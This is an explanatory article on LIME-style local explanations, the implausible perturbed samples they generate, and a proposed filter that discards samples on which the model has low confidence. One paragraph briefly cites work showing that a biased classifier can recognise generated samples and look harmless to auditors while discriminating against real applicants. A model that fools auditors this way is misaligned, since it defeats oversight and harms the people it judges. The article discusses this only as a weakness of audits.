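# Filtering perturbed samples by model confidence in local explanation methods

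## How local explanations use generated inputs, and why many are implausible

Local explanation methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. They make altered copies of an input, run the model on the copies, and infer from its outputs which parts of the input mattered. Many of the copies are unlike anything in the model's training data. Confidence filtering is a proposed fix that discards the copies on which the model has low confidence, in the hope that those are the unrealistic ones.

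A classifier takes an input, such as a patient record, a text or an image, and returns a probability for each of several classes. A local explanation gives the reasons for a classifier's output on one input, rather than describing how the model behaves in general. If a model predicts flu for a patient, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

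The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only has to query the classifier and needs no access to its internals. This makes LIME easy to apply, and it is widely used. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025.

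### LIME step by step

The explained model, $f$, is the classifier, and the explained input, $x$, is the input whose prediction needs explaining. The output $f(x)$ is the probability of one chosen class. With several classes, LIME explains each separately.

LIME first represents the input $x$ as parts that a person can interpret. For a text, the parts are its words, and for an image, they are superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. The representation $x'$ is a string with a one for each part. LIME then changes some ones to zeros at random to get a new string $z'$, and builds the corresponding text or image $z$, called a perturbed sample. It runs the model being explained on $z$, records the output $f(z)$, and repeats the procedure hundreds or thousands of times.

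What comes out is a small dataset of strings paired with probabilities. To this dataset LIME fits a surrogate $g$, a model simple enough to read, usually a weighted sum of the parts. The general objective is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is the set of allowed surrogates, $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

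$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The second formula is the proximity kernel, where $D$ is a distance between the explained input and the perturbed sample, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, so the user has at most $K$ to read. Because solving that problem exactly is intractable, LIME approximates it by picking $K$ parts with the lasso (a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero) and then using least squares to fit the coefficients that form the explanation.

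In a worked example from Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, a decision tree gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. Of the five perturbed samples shown, the two that keep "channel!" still score 0.99 and the three that lack it score 0.17. The surrogate therefore gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient and the other listed words a coefficient of zero. This explanation seems right, but one of the samples used to produce it is "Christmas Song visit my ;)", which a real user is unlikely to post.

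The standard check on a surrogate is its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the explained model's outputs on some stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes it as an expected squared disagreement,

$$D_{\mu}(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(X)-f(X))^2\bigr],$$

with lower values better. The subscript $\mu$, the distribution of inputs used for scoring, does a lot of work here. The documentation of the LIME software package lists an $R^2$ score among the outputs, and the package computes it on the perturbed samples themselves. A surrogate can score well there and badly on real inputs, or well on average and badly close to $x$ (Burger found about twice the average error close to the explained inputs in a synthetic test). High fidelity also leaves open whether the explained model is any good, since a faithful surrogate copies its mistakes.

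### Making the samples

The recipe for perturbed samples differs by type of data, and the differences matter for what goes wrong.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes LIME's default sampling for text. If the document has $d$ distinct words, LIME draws a number between 1 and $d$, all equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random, removing every occurrence of each. This removes about half of the vocabulary on average. For images, LIME replaces each superpixel with its mean colour with probability one half, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), so about half of the image is replaced on average.

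In principle the kernel discounts the most damaged samples. How much it does so is less clear than one would like. In both of these accounts the default distance is the cosine distance between the strings, and a sample with a share $t$ of its parts missing gets the weight

$$\psi(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu=0.25.$$

At $t=0.5$ the weight is about 0.50, so a text with half its words removed still counts half as much as the original. The weight drops to around 0.02 only near $t=0.9$. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, instead use the straight-line distance between the strings with a width of 0.25, which gives an image with 10 of 20 superpixels missing a weight of roughly $10^{-70}$. On their account, the damaged samples barely influence the fit, but there are almost no other samples to fit. Under either formula, the samples lie far from $x$. Tan and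 colleagues put the typical distance at about 0.7 times the length of the image vector on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Tables need a different procedure because LIME cannot delete a value such as a person's age. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default for numerical columns. LIME divides each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each new sample, it picks a bin at random in each column, then draws a value from a Gaussian truncated to that bin, with the bin's mean and spread. The string $z'$ has a one for each column where the sample falls in the same bin as $x$.

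This sampler is hardly local. With six columns, the chance of matching $x$ in every bin is $1/4^6$, or about one of the default 5,000 samples. The kernel does little to compensate. It gives a sample that differs from $x$ in $k$ of $d$ bins the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$. The default width $\nu$ is $\sqrt{0.75d}$ according to Garreau and von Luxburg and $0.75\sqrt{d}$ according to Molnar's chapter. A sample that differs in every column therefore keeps a weight of 0.51 with the first width or 0.41 with the second.

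### Independent changes break relations between features

All three recipes change the parts of an input independently of one another, which is not how real inputs vary. Garreau and von Luxburg note that two columns may be highly correlated in the training data and "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". If two columns rise together so closely that every real row falls in the same quartile on both, LIME's independent draws put them in the same quartile only one time in four. The other three quarters of the samples combine values that never occur together in real rows. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies ignoring dependencies as a source of inconsistent explanations.

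Perturbing text or images can also produce implausible inputs. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared 10,000 photographs with 50,000 perturbed copies using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the internal features of an image network. The distance was 30.5 for copies with LIME's flat-coloured patches and 6.7 for copies in which a generative model had filled the gaps. A flat patch can also fail to remove the object it covers, because its outline may still reveal the object.

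In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared sets of perturbed samples with sets of real data, using a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. For each of 717 test posts, they compared LIME's samples with the nearest training posts using maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test that checks whether two sets of data could share one distribution. The test rejected a common distribution for 417 posts with two items per set, and for all of them with 20 or more. When they ran the test on the classifier's outputs, it rejected for 33% of posts at two items, 72% at 20 and 100% at 200. On ImageNet, they used random images of the predicted class instead of near neighbours, and every test on 188 images rejected a common distribution, for both inputs and outputs.

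These results are weaker evidence of implausible samples than they seem. A thousand variants of one post would differ as a set from a thousand separate posts even if each variant read naturally. The reported discrepancy also grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of items (on ImageNet, from 13.2 at 100 items to 26.2 at 200), which suggests that the statistic scales with sample size, not that the shift worsens. The finding about outputs is more useful because LIME fits the surrogate to those outputs. Rahnama and Boström also measured fidelity, as $1/(|f-g|+1)$, and found that it was low but fell as the shift grew in only some cases.

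### Impossible, rare, or merely in the wrong format

Burger's paper separates several distinct faults that can make a sample "unrealistic". Some samples are impossible, such as those with a negative capital gain or a working week of 200 hours. Burger measures the share of generated samples that break explicitly stated constraints. Other samples are possible but rare, such as a tumour whose cell nuclei have a small radius and a large perimeter. Whether a sample counts as rare depends on a reference dataset and a cut-off, whereas impossibility depends only on the stated constraints. A third group merely has the wrong format. No census table records an age of 38.4, but people of that age exist. A decision tree trained on whole-number ages will give 38.4 the same answer as 38 or 39, so this fault probably does no harm there.

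Burger's second experiment measures the first two faults separately. To measure impossible values, it uses five numerical columns (age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours) from the Adult dataset, which contains US census records and is commonly used to predict income. Burger chose 250 inputs to explain across ten random splits of the data and generated 5,000 samples around each with three samplers. The first added independent Gaussian noise to each column. The second added Gaussian noise with the same covariances as the training data, so correlated columns moved together. The third resampled whole records from the 150 nearest training rows.

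Independent noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of samples and covariance-preserving noise in 73.2%, while redrawn records never broke one. Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses, and these columns are concentrated at zero. If both are zero at $x$, symmetric noise pushes each below zero half the time, so both stay non-negative in only a quarter of samples and at least one goes negative in 75%, close to the observed rates. Inputs with a recorded gain or loss lower the average because they start above zero. Matching the covariance can't fix this because correlated Gaussian noise still pushes values below zero.

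When features are strongly correlated, sampling that preserves their covariance produces far fewer rare combinations than independent sampling, but it does nothing to prevent impossible values. Burger first tested this on a synthetic pair of features with a correlation of 0.95, counting a sample as low-density if it fell below the 10th percentile of density for real draws. With noise at half the features' natural spread, 38.3% of independent samples were low-density, compared with 1.2% of covariance-preserving samples. At full spread, the figures were 66.8% and 17.7%. Burger found the same contrast in a dataset of breast tumours, using distance to the nearest real records to decide which samples were low-density. For mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of about 0.998, independent noise gave 66.4% low-density samples and covariance-preserving noise 11.7%. For mean radius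 and mean texture, which have a correlation of only 0.31, the rates were nearly equal, at 7.5% and 7.3%.

None of those samplers is LIME's own. Burger ran LIME's sampler on a different selection of Adult columns: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation, and relationship, the last four of which are categorical. Only 0.2% of its samples broke a physical constraint, but this doesn't show that the sampler is better, because the selection left out the two columns behind most of the earlier violations. Another 4.5% broke the dataset's own admission rules, such as being over 16, and 5.3% fell outside the observed range of values. Non-integer numbers appeared in 99.9% of the samples, but this difference in format is not a sensible reason to call them invalid.

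These figures only partly apply to LIME's default settings, because Burger switched off binning and used plain Gaussian draws for the numerical columns. By default, LIME truncates each draw to its bin, which keeps values within the range of the training data, but it still samples each column independently.

### What the samples do to the explanation

Burger's third experiment used the same six columns to test whether the choice of sampler changes the explanation. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, and Burger again explained 250 inputs. For each input, Burger built six neighbourhoods of 1,500 samples and fitted a surrogate to each with LIME's own weighting and regression. The reference neighbourhood contained whole records redrawn from the 150 nearest training rows. A second draw from the same rows showed how much the explanation changes by chance alone. Three more neighbourhoods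 were made by shuffling columns within the reference neighbourhood, which keeps every column's values but breaks the links between columns. The last used LIME's native sampler.

Burger scored every surrogate on the 50 nearest real records held back from training. A separate detector flagged a sample as anomalous if it lay farther from real records than 90% of real records do.

| Sampler | Squared disagreement with the model | Top feature differs from reference | Samples flagged |
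|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records (reference) | 0.0064 | – | 4.2% |
| Whole records, second draw | 0.0064 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| Native LIME | 0.0172 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

The detector flagged 35.9% of native LIME's samples, compared with 10.1% of real held-out records. Redrawn records were flagged less often than real ones, presumably because they come from denser parts of the data. Native LIME's surrogates were also less faithful than the reference surrogates in all ten splits. Their typical error, calculated from squared disagreement, was about 13 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the reference. About 18% of their outputs on real records were below 0 or above 1, and so were not valid probabilities, compared with under 4% for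 the reference.

Burger warns against attributing the result in the last row to implausible samples. Native LIME draws from the whole training population instead of a neighbourhood, spreads its samples more widely, reaches values the other samplers can't, and ignores dependence between columns. Because these differences occur together, the experiment can't show which of them makes the result worse. Broken dependence may not be the main cause, since shuffling every column barely raised the anomaly rate or the disagreement. But that shuffling took place among 150 similar people, where there may have been little dependence to break. The scoring also favours the local samplers, because they drew on the same kind of nearby real records that Burger used for the test.

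Perhaps more worrying, shuffling all the columns changed the top-ranked feature for one explained input in five, more than double the 8% that chance alone produced, while fidelity hardly changed. Two surrogates can match the model about equally well on nearby real records and still disagree about which feature mattered most. A good fidelity score therefore doesn't guarantee that the coefficients the user reads are reliable.

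The samples affect the explanation because LIME's loss uses only the explained model's outputs $f(z)$ on them, and the surrogate is the linear function that best fits those outputs. Mihaila and colleagues argue that a model trained on natural text gives unreliable outputs for fragments like "movie bad", which add noise to the fit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further and calls a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation". It also cites work by Hooker and colleagues on a related problem with images. When greying out a patch lowers the predicted probability, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the patch was evidence for the class or the model is just responding badly to a damaged image.

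One reasonable reply, which Burger also makes, is that the model does produce those outputs, and someone testing its robustness may want to know about them. An implausible sample doesn't by itself prove the surrogate wrong. But an explanation of why one applicant was refused a loan usually concerns applicants who could exist, and LIME's objective doesn't account for that. The kernel $\pi_x$ depends only on distance, so a plausible sample and an impossible one at the same distance from $x$ get equal weight when the surrogate is fitted.

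## The confidence filter and the argument for it

LIME weights each perturbed sample by its distance from the explained input. The confidence filter also drops every sample on which the explained model is unconfident, however close that sample is to the input.

### The procedure

Suppose the explained model returns a probability $f_k(z)$ for each of $K$ classes. Its confidence on a perturbed sample $z$ is the highest of these:

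$$c(z)=\max_{k} f_k(z).$$

To explain a prediction using $N$ samples and a threshold $\tau$:

1. Generate a perturbed sample $z$ in the usual way.
2. Query the explained model on $z$ and record the probabilities.
3. Compute $c(z)$.
4. Keep $z$ if $c(z)\ge\tau$, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until $N$ samples have passed, or stop after a fixed number of queries and accept fewer.
6. Fit the surrogate to the samples that passed.

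For LIME, the last step minimises the same loss as before over a smaller set:

$$\sum_{z,\,z'\,:\;c(z)\ge\tau} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Confidence can't fall below $1/K$ for $K$ classes, so with two classes a threshold of 0.5 or less removes nothing. A threshold above the model's confidence on the explained input $x$ would exclude $x$ itself.

In the spam example from Molnar's chapter, the filter's effect depends heavily on the threshold. The model's confidence is 0.99 on the two samples that keep "channel!" and 0.83 on the three that lack it, which it classifies as genuine comments. With $\tau=0.8$, all five samples pass, including the odd fragment "Christmas Song visit my ;)". With $\tau=0.9$, the filter removes that fragment but also every other sample without "channel!", so the surrogate cannot estimate that word's effect.

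The filter's main attraction is that it needs no extra model or training data. Anyone who can query the classifier can use it, as long as the classifier returns probabilities and not only labels. Its drawback is the number of queries it needs. If a share $r$ of the samples passes, collecting $N$ of them takes about $N/r$ queries. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples for tables and a retention rate of 20%, that is 25,000 queries, 20,000 of them for samples the filter discards. Samples can't be screened beforehand, because computing the confidence takes a query. The retention rate also varies between explained inputs, and if it is close to zero the loop may never finish, so in practice step 5 needs a cap. Without refilling, the number of queries stays at $N$, but the surrogate gets only about $rN$ samples.

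### Four premises

The argument for discarding these samples has four premises:

1. Models respond unreliably to implausible inputs.
2. Models are less confident on implausible inputs than on plausible ones.
3. Low confidence therefore marks a perturbed sample as implausible.
4. A local explanation should rest on plausible inputs.

Decent evidence supports the claim that models respond unreliably to perturbed samples. Training constrains a network's outputs on inputs like the training data, but much less elsewhere. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that when an explanation method removes features, the result depends partly on the random weights with which the network began training. Readers of an explanation aren't interested in those initial weights. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box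 Classifiers* (2020) gives an example in which replacing the bird in a photograph with Gaussian noise lowered the predicted probability from 0.44 to 0.19, but replacing the background lowered it further, to 0.16. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the background matters more than the bird, but the noise itself may well be what disturbs the classifier. The figures also don't show whether the model became unsure or moved its probability to another class, and the filter would catch the damaged images only if the model became unsure.

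The two claims about confidence are empirical, and the evidence on them comes later. But even if models are less confident on implausible inputs on average, low confidence may still be a poor marker of them. In a hypothetical case, half of the perturbed samples are implausible, and the model is unconfident on 60% of those and on 30% of the plausible ones. The filter then discards 45% of all samples, and a third of the discarded samples are plausible. Of the samples it keeps, 36% are still implausible (0.20 out of 0.55). So the filter's value depends on how large the difference in confidence is, and on how often the model is unsure about ordinary inputs.

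### Should an explanation rest on plausible inputs?

This premise is about what explanations are for, so measuring confidence can't show whether it is right. Burger objects that a model's behaviour on strange inputs is still its behaviour. That objection matters to someone debugging a model, because models do receive corrupted records in practice.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which biased classifiers got innocuous explanations from LIME because its samples differed from real data. A classifier that can recognise generated samples can discriminate against real applicants and behave harmlessly on the samples. An auditor therefore has a good reason to want plausible samples, but not to use a confidence filter, because a deceptive classifier can return high probabilities on the samples it recognises.

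Researchers have had much the same argument about Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. The calculation needs the model's expected output when only a set $S$ of features is known, and there are two ways to define it:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

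The observational version fills in the unknown features with values that tend to accompany the known ones. The interventional version fills them in regardless of the known ones, as LIME's samplers do, so it evaluates the model on what critics call "impossible data points". But the observational version can give credit to features the model never uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index isn't an input, so its interventional value is zero, but its observational value is nonzero because it correlates with features that are inputs.

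Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. Their example of being "true to the model" is a bank's loan decisions. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then changed the top-ranked features to their means, one at a time, for up to ten features. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because for a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ and feature means $\mu$, the interventional value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is how much the output falls when that feature moves to its mean.

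Their example of being "true to the data" is a search for the genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug. They simulated the response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit across correlated genes. Interventional values worked about as well when the lasso was replaced with elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the matrices for the observational values took six hours.

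Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, which counts against requiring plausible inputs as a general rule. However, all their models were linear, and in a linear model each feature has the same effect everywhere, so implausible inputs do no damage. Their loan experiment can't show what happens with a model that behaves erratically away from its training data, where an explanation can be true to the model and still describe quirks that will never affect any applicant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between these approaches a "source of controversy".

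Preferring plausible samples therefore seems right for someone who wants to know how a model treats the inputs it will actually receive, but not for someone testing its robustness. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) makes the related point that the choice of neighbourhood determines what a surrogate's explanation means. By that reasoning, a filtered explanation describes the model's behaviour only on perturbed samples where its confidence is fairly high.

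The filter removes the samples needed to explain why a model is unsure about an input. To explain why a classifier has declined to classify an input, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, generate neighbours of that input, label each one as rejected or accepted, and fit a decision tree to the labels. They therefore have to keep the low-certainty neighbours. To test the method, they added noise to 30% of the features and explained the rejections that the noise caused. The tree's feature importances recovered between 18% and 58% of the noisy features, depending on the dataset and classifier.

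### Where the idea comes from

The filter has the same form as the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. A classifier with a reject option may decline to answer. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $t$. Answering with the most likely class has an expected cost of $1-c(x)$, so declining is cheaper whenever

$$c(x)<1-t.$$

Artelt and colleagues describe the general version, which rejects an input when a chosen measure of certainty falls below a threshold. They give the example of a mail filter that passes messages to a person when their classification is uncertain.

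The confidence filter is less like Chow's rule than it seems. Chow's rule derives its threshold from the costs of errors and rejections, but an explanation has no obvious cost that would determine $\tau$. More importantly, Chow's rule rejects inputs to avoid errors, and errors are common on real inputs that are ambiguous. It should reject a real email that could be either spam or a newsletter, for example, so its rejection of an input is no reason to think the input is implausible.

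In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply rejection to the input being explained, not to its perturbed samples. Their method withholds an explanation if the model was trained on too little data like $x$. If $x$ is merely ambiguous, the method explains it using a similar training example from another class.

Image generation offers a closer precedent. In *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019) built a model that generates images of a requested class, and used a classifier trained on ImageNet to discard the poor ones. They reasoned that the closer an image is to real data, the more likely a classifier is to recognise it as the intended class. Discarding low-scoring images cut the Fréchet inception distance from about 30 to about 10, but made the remaining images less diverse. This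 is a large improvement, since real photographs that had gone through the model's compression also scored about 10. However, the distance is also computed from an image classifier's features, so it is not fully independent of the filtering method.

Razavi and colleagues had two advantages that a confidence filter lacks. They knew which class each image should show, so an image that the classifier confidently assigned to another class got a low score. A perturbed sample has no intended class, so a confident mistake passes the filter. Razavi and colleagues also scored the images with a separate classifier, whereas the confidence filter relies on the model being explained, even though the reason for filtering is that this model is unreliable on some of the samples.

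### Published methods that come close

Very few published explanation methods, and possibly none, seem to use exactly this filter. The survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 LIME techniques and describes none of them as discarding samples on which the explained model is unconfident. Searches of preprints find no example either, although they could easily miss one.

Some methods discard samples by other criteria. According to the survey, C-LIME excludes anomalous samples that lie far from the local neighbourhood. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) checks generated images with a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. Qiu and colleagues call dropping out-of-distribution samples an "intuitive" solution, but they reject it in favour of weighting the samples, because a threshold treats all samples that pass as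 equally good and may be too hard for end users to set. The difficulty of setting a threshold also weakens the claim that the confidence filter needs no data, because without some real inputs a user can't tell whether a confidence of 0.8 is unusually low for the model.

Other methods seek out low-confidence samples instead. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) describes US-LIME, which selects samples close to both the explained input and the decision boundary. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) flags samples whose confidence falls below a threshold, set one standard deviation from the mean confidence, and generates more samples around them. LUX treats low confidence as a sign that the decision boundary is near, and the boundary is where a surrogate can learn what would change the prediction. If this interpretation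 is right, the filter discards some of the most informative samples, though a low-confidence sample can be both implausible and near the boundary.

### Other uses of confidence in explanations

Three other ideas are easy to confuse with the filter because they also involve confidence or a threshold.

Anchors, a later method by LIME's creators, explains a prediction with a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not bad', the model predicts positive", and sets a threshold for the rule's precision. Precision is the share of samples satisfying the rule that get the same predicted class as the explained input. It doesn't measure the model's confidence on individual samples, so a rule can have perfect precision even if that confidence is only 0.51 on every sample.

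Another is uncertainty about the explanation itself. BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, returns LIME's coefficients together with credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the true coefficient with a stated probability. It treats the explained model's output as a linear function plus an error:

$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

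where $\phi$ holds the coefficients and $z$ stands for the sample's representation. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the intervals overlapped too much after 100 samples to say which feature mattered most, but after 2,000 samples there was a clear answer. From an initial batch of $S$ samples, BayesLIME can also estimate how many more it needs to reach a chosen interval width $W$ at confidence level $\alpha$:

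$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,\bigl[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2}-S.$$

Here $s_S^2$ is the weighted squared error of the fit, $\bar\pi_S$ is the average proximity weight, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the matching normal quantile (1.96 for 95%). Halving the interval width takes four times as many samples in total. Filtering without refilling therefore makes the intervals roughly twice as wide if a quarter of the samples pass and nothing else changes.

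These intervals shrink towards zero as samples accumulate, even if every sample is impossible, so they don't measure plausibility. BayesLIME can also choose to query the model on samples where the surrogate's prediction is least certain. Slack and colleagues report that this makes the process up to twice as fast. Unlike the confidence filter, BayesLIME can rank candidates before querying the explained model, because the surrogate's uncertainty about a sample doesn't depend on the model's output for it.

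The last is an explanation that guarantees a minimum confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other features take. Such a set can cover inputs that the model classifies with low confidence. For one person in the Adult census data, the model's confidence was 0.98, but the five feature values in the explanation guaranteed only 0.51. The paper's method starts with all the feature values fixed and tries releasing them one at a time. After each release, a solver finds the lowest confidence among all inputs that match the values still fixed, and the feature stays released only if this minimum meets the threshold. For the same person, the method found six values that guaranteed 0.89. For emails in one class of a spam dataset with 57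 features, the strictest setting raised the average guarantee from 0.52 to 0.89 and the average length from 13 features to 19.

This method uses a confidence threshold in almost the opposite way to the filter. The filter ignores low-confidence inputs, whereas Chagas and colleagues search for them and keep a feature value fixed whenever freeing it would allow a low-confidence input. Unlike LIME, the search needs access to the model's internal structure. It also covers every combination of values for the free features, including impossible ones, so a single impossible input can force the explanation to keep a feature it could otherwise drop.

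## Defining confidence without reference to the predicted class

The filter described so far uses the highest class probability, whichever class has it. A filter that uses the probability of the class predicted for $x$ looks almost the same, but it ruins the explanation.

### The class-specific mistake

Suppose the explained model predicts spam for $x$, and the filter keeps a perturbed sample only if its spam probability is at least a threshold $\tau = 0.8$. The filter then removes every sample that changed the prediction, and the remaining outputs all lie between 0.8 and 1. LIME in effect estimates a word's influence by comparing samples with and without the word. After filtering, the mean outputs of these two groups can differ by at most 0.2, or $1-\tau$ in general. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the limit on how important any word can look.

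In Molnar's spam example, a class-specific filter at 0.8 keeps only the two samples with "channel!", which leaves no samples without the word to compare them with. A filter on the highest class probability, at the same threshold, keeps all five. With two classes, this filter keeps outputs from 0 to 0.2 as well as those from 0.8 to 1, so the mean outputs of the two groups can still differ by as much as 1.

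At least one published method uses a class-specific measure of confidence. *MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) explains a chest X-ray classifier and discards low-certainty samples as probably out-of-distribution, but it measures certainty as the probability of the disease being explained. It first hides one superpixel at a time. If the disease's probability doesn't exceed a threshold, it discards the sample and never hides that superpixel again. It then hides growing groups of adjacent superpixels from those that remain, applying the same test each time.

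As described, this procedure keeps a superpixel visible in every retained sample if hiding it alone makes the disease's probability fall sharply. A surrogate can't estimate the effect of a superpixel that never changes, so the method may miss the ones that matter most. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar nevertheless report that its explanations are closer than LIME's to the regions annotators marked on the X-rays. That comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because their method also replaces LIME's random sampling with a fixed search.

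They did not use the highest class probability because an X-ray can show several diseases at once, so the probabilities need not sum to one, and the highest may belong to a different disease from the one being explained. The class-independent solution treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question and uses $\max(p, 1-p)$, which counts a probability of 0.02 as a confident "no". Requiring a high probability for one particular class makes sense when an explanation is meant to guarantee that class, as in the method of Chagas and colleagues, but LIME needs samples that show what lowers the probability.

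### Measures computed from a single output

A measure of confidence is class-independent if swapping the class labels leaves its value unchanged. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the two highest class probabilities for a perturbed sample $z$, and let $\ell_k$ be the logits, the raw scores that a neural network converts into probabilities. Four common measures qualify:

$$c_{\max}=p_{(1)}, \qquad c_{\text{margin}}=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)},$$

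$$c_{\text{entropy}}=1+\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k} f_k(z)\log f_k(z), \qquad c_{\text{energy}}=\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k(z)}.$$

The entropy measure is one minus the normalised entropy, so it runs from 0 when all $K$ classes are equally likely to 1 when one class has all the probability. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) compares versions of all four measures, with different signs and scaling, as ways to decide which predictions to accept.

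With two classes, the highest probability, the margin and the entropy measure rank samples identically, as Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, point out. If the highest probability is $p$, the margin is $2p-1$ and the entropy measure is $1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Both rise steadily as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 1, so any threshold on one measure has an exact equivalent on the others:

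| Highest probability | Margin | One minus normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

With two classes, the choice of measure therefore doesn't matter, as long as the threshold is converted when the measure changes. A threshold of 0.8 requires a highest probability of 0.8, 0.9 or about 0.97, depending on the measure. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, use the margin for a model that predicts income, and write it as $|2P(x)-1|$, which is the same whichever class $P$ refers to. In one of their examples, the model predicts with a confidence of 43.6% that a married service worker earns less than $50,000. This corresponds to a highest probability of 0.72, although it could be misread as less than even odds.

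### Three or more classes

With more classes, the measures can disagree about which samples to keep. Suppose an image classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck, and gives these outputs for two perturbed samples:

| Output (cat, dog, truck) | Highest probability | Margin | One minus normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.37 |
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

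The two samples have the same highest probability, so any threshold on it keeps both or neither. A margin threshold of 0.2 keeps only the sample whose most probable class is cat, and an entropy threshold of 0.2 keeps only the one that is evenly split between cat and dog.

Entropy seems somewhat better than the margin for filtering out implausible inputs. A real photograph might easily show an animal that could be a cat or a dog. An output that gives all three classes similar probabilities is closer to what one would expect for an image with nothing recognisable in it, although models don't always produce uncertain outputs for such images. The margin is zero wherever the top two classes tie, so filtering by margin always removes the samples nearest the decision boundary, which is a drawback for the surrogate.

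The margin and the entropy measure can disagree more when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes, an even split between two of them still gives a margin of zero, but an entropy measure of 0.90. A strict threshold on the highest probability limits the disagreement. For example, with three classes and a highest probability of 0.8, the margin must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, and the entropy measure between 0.42 and 0.54.

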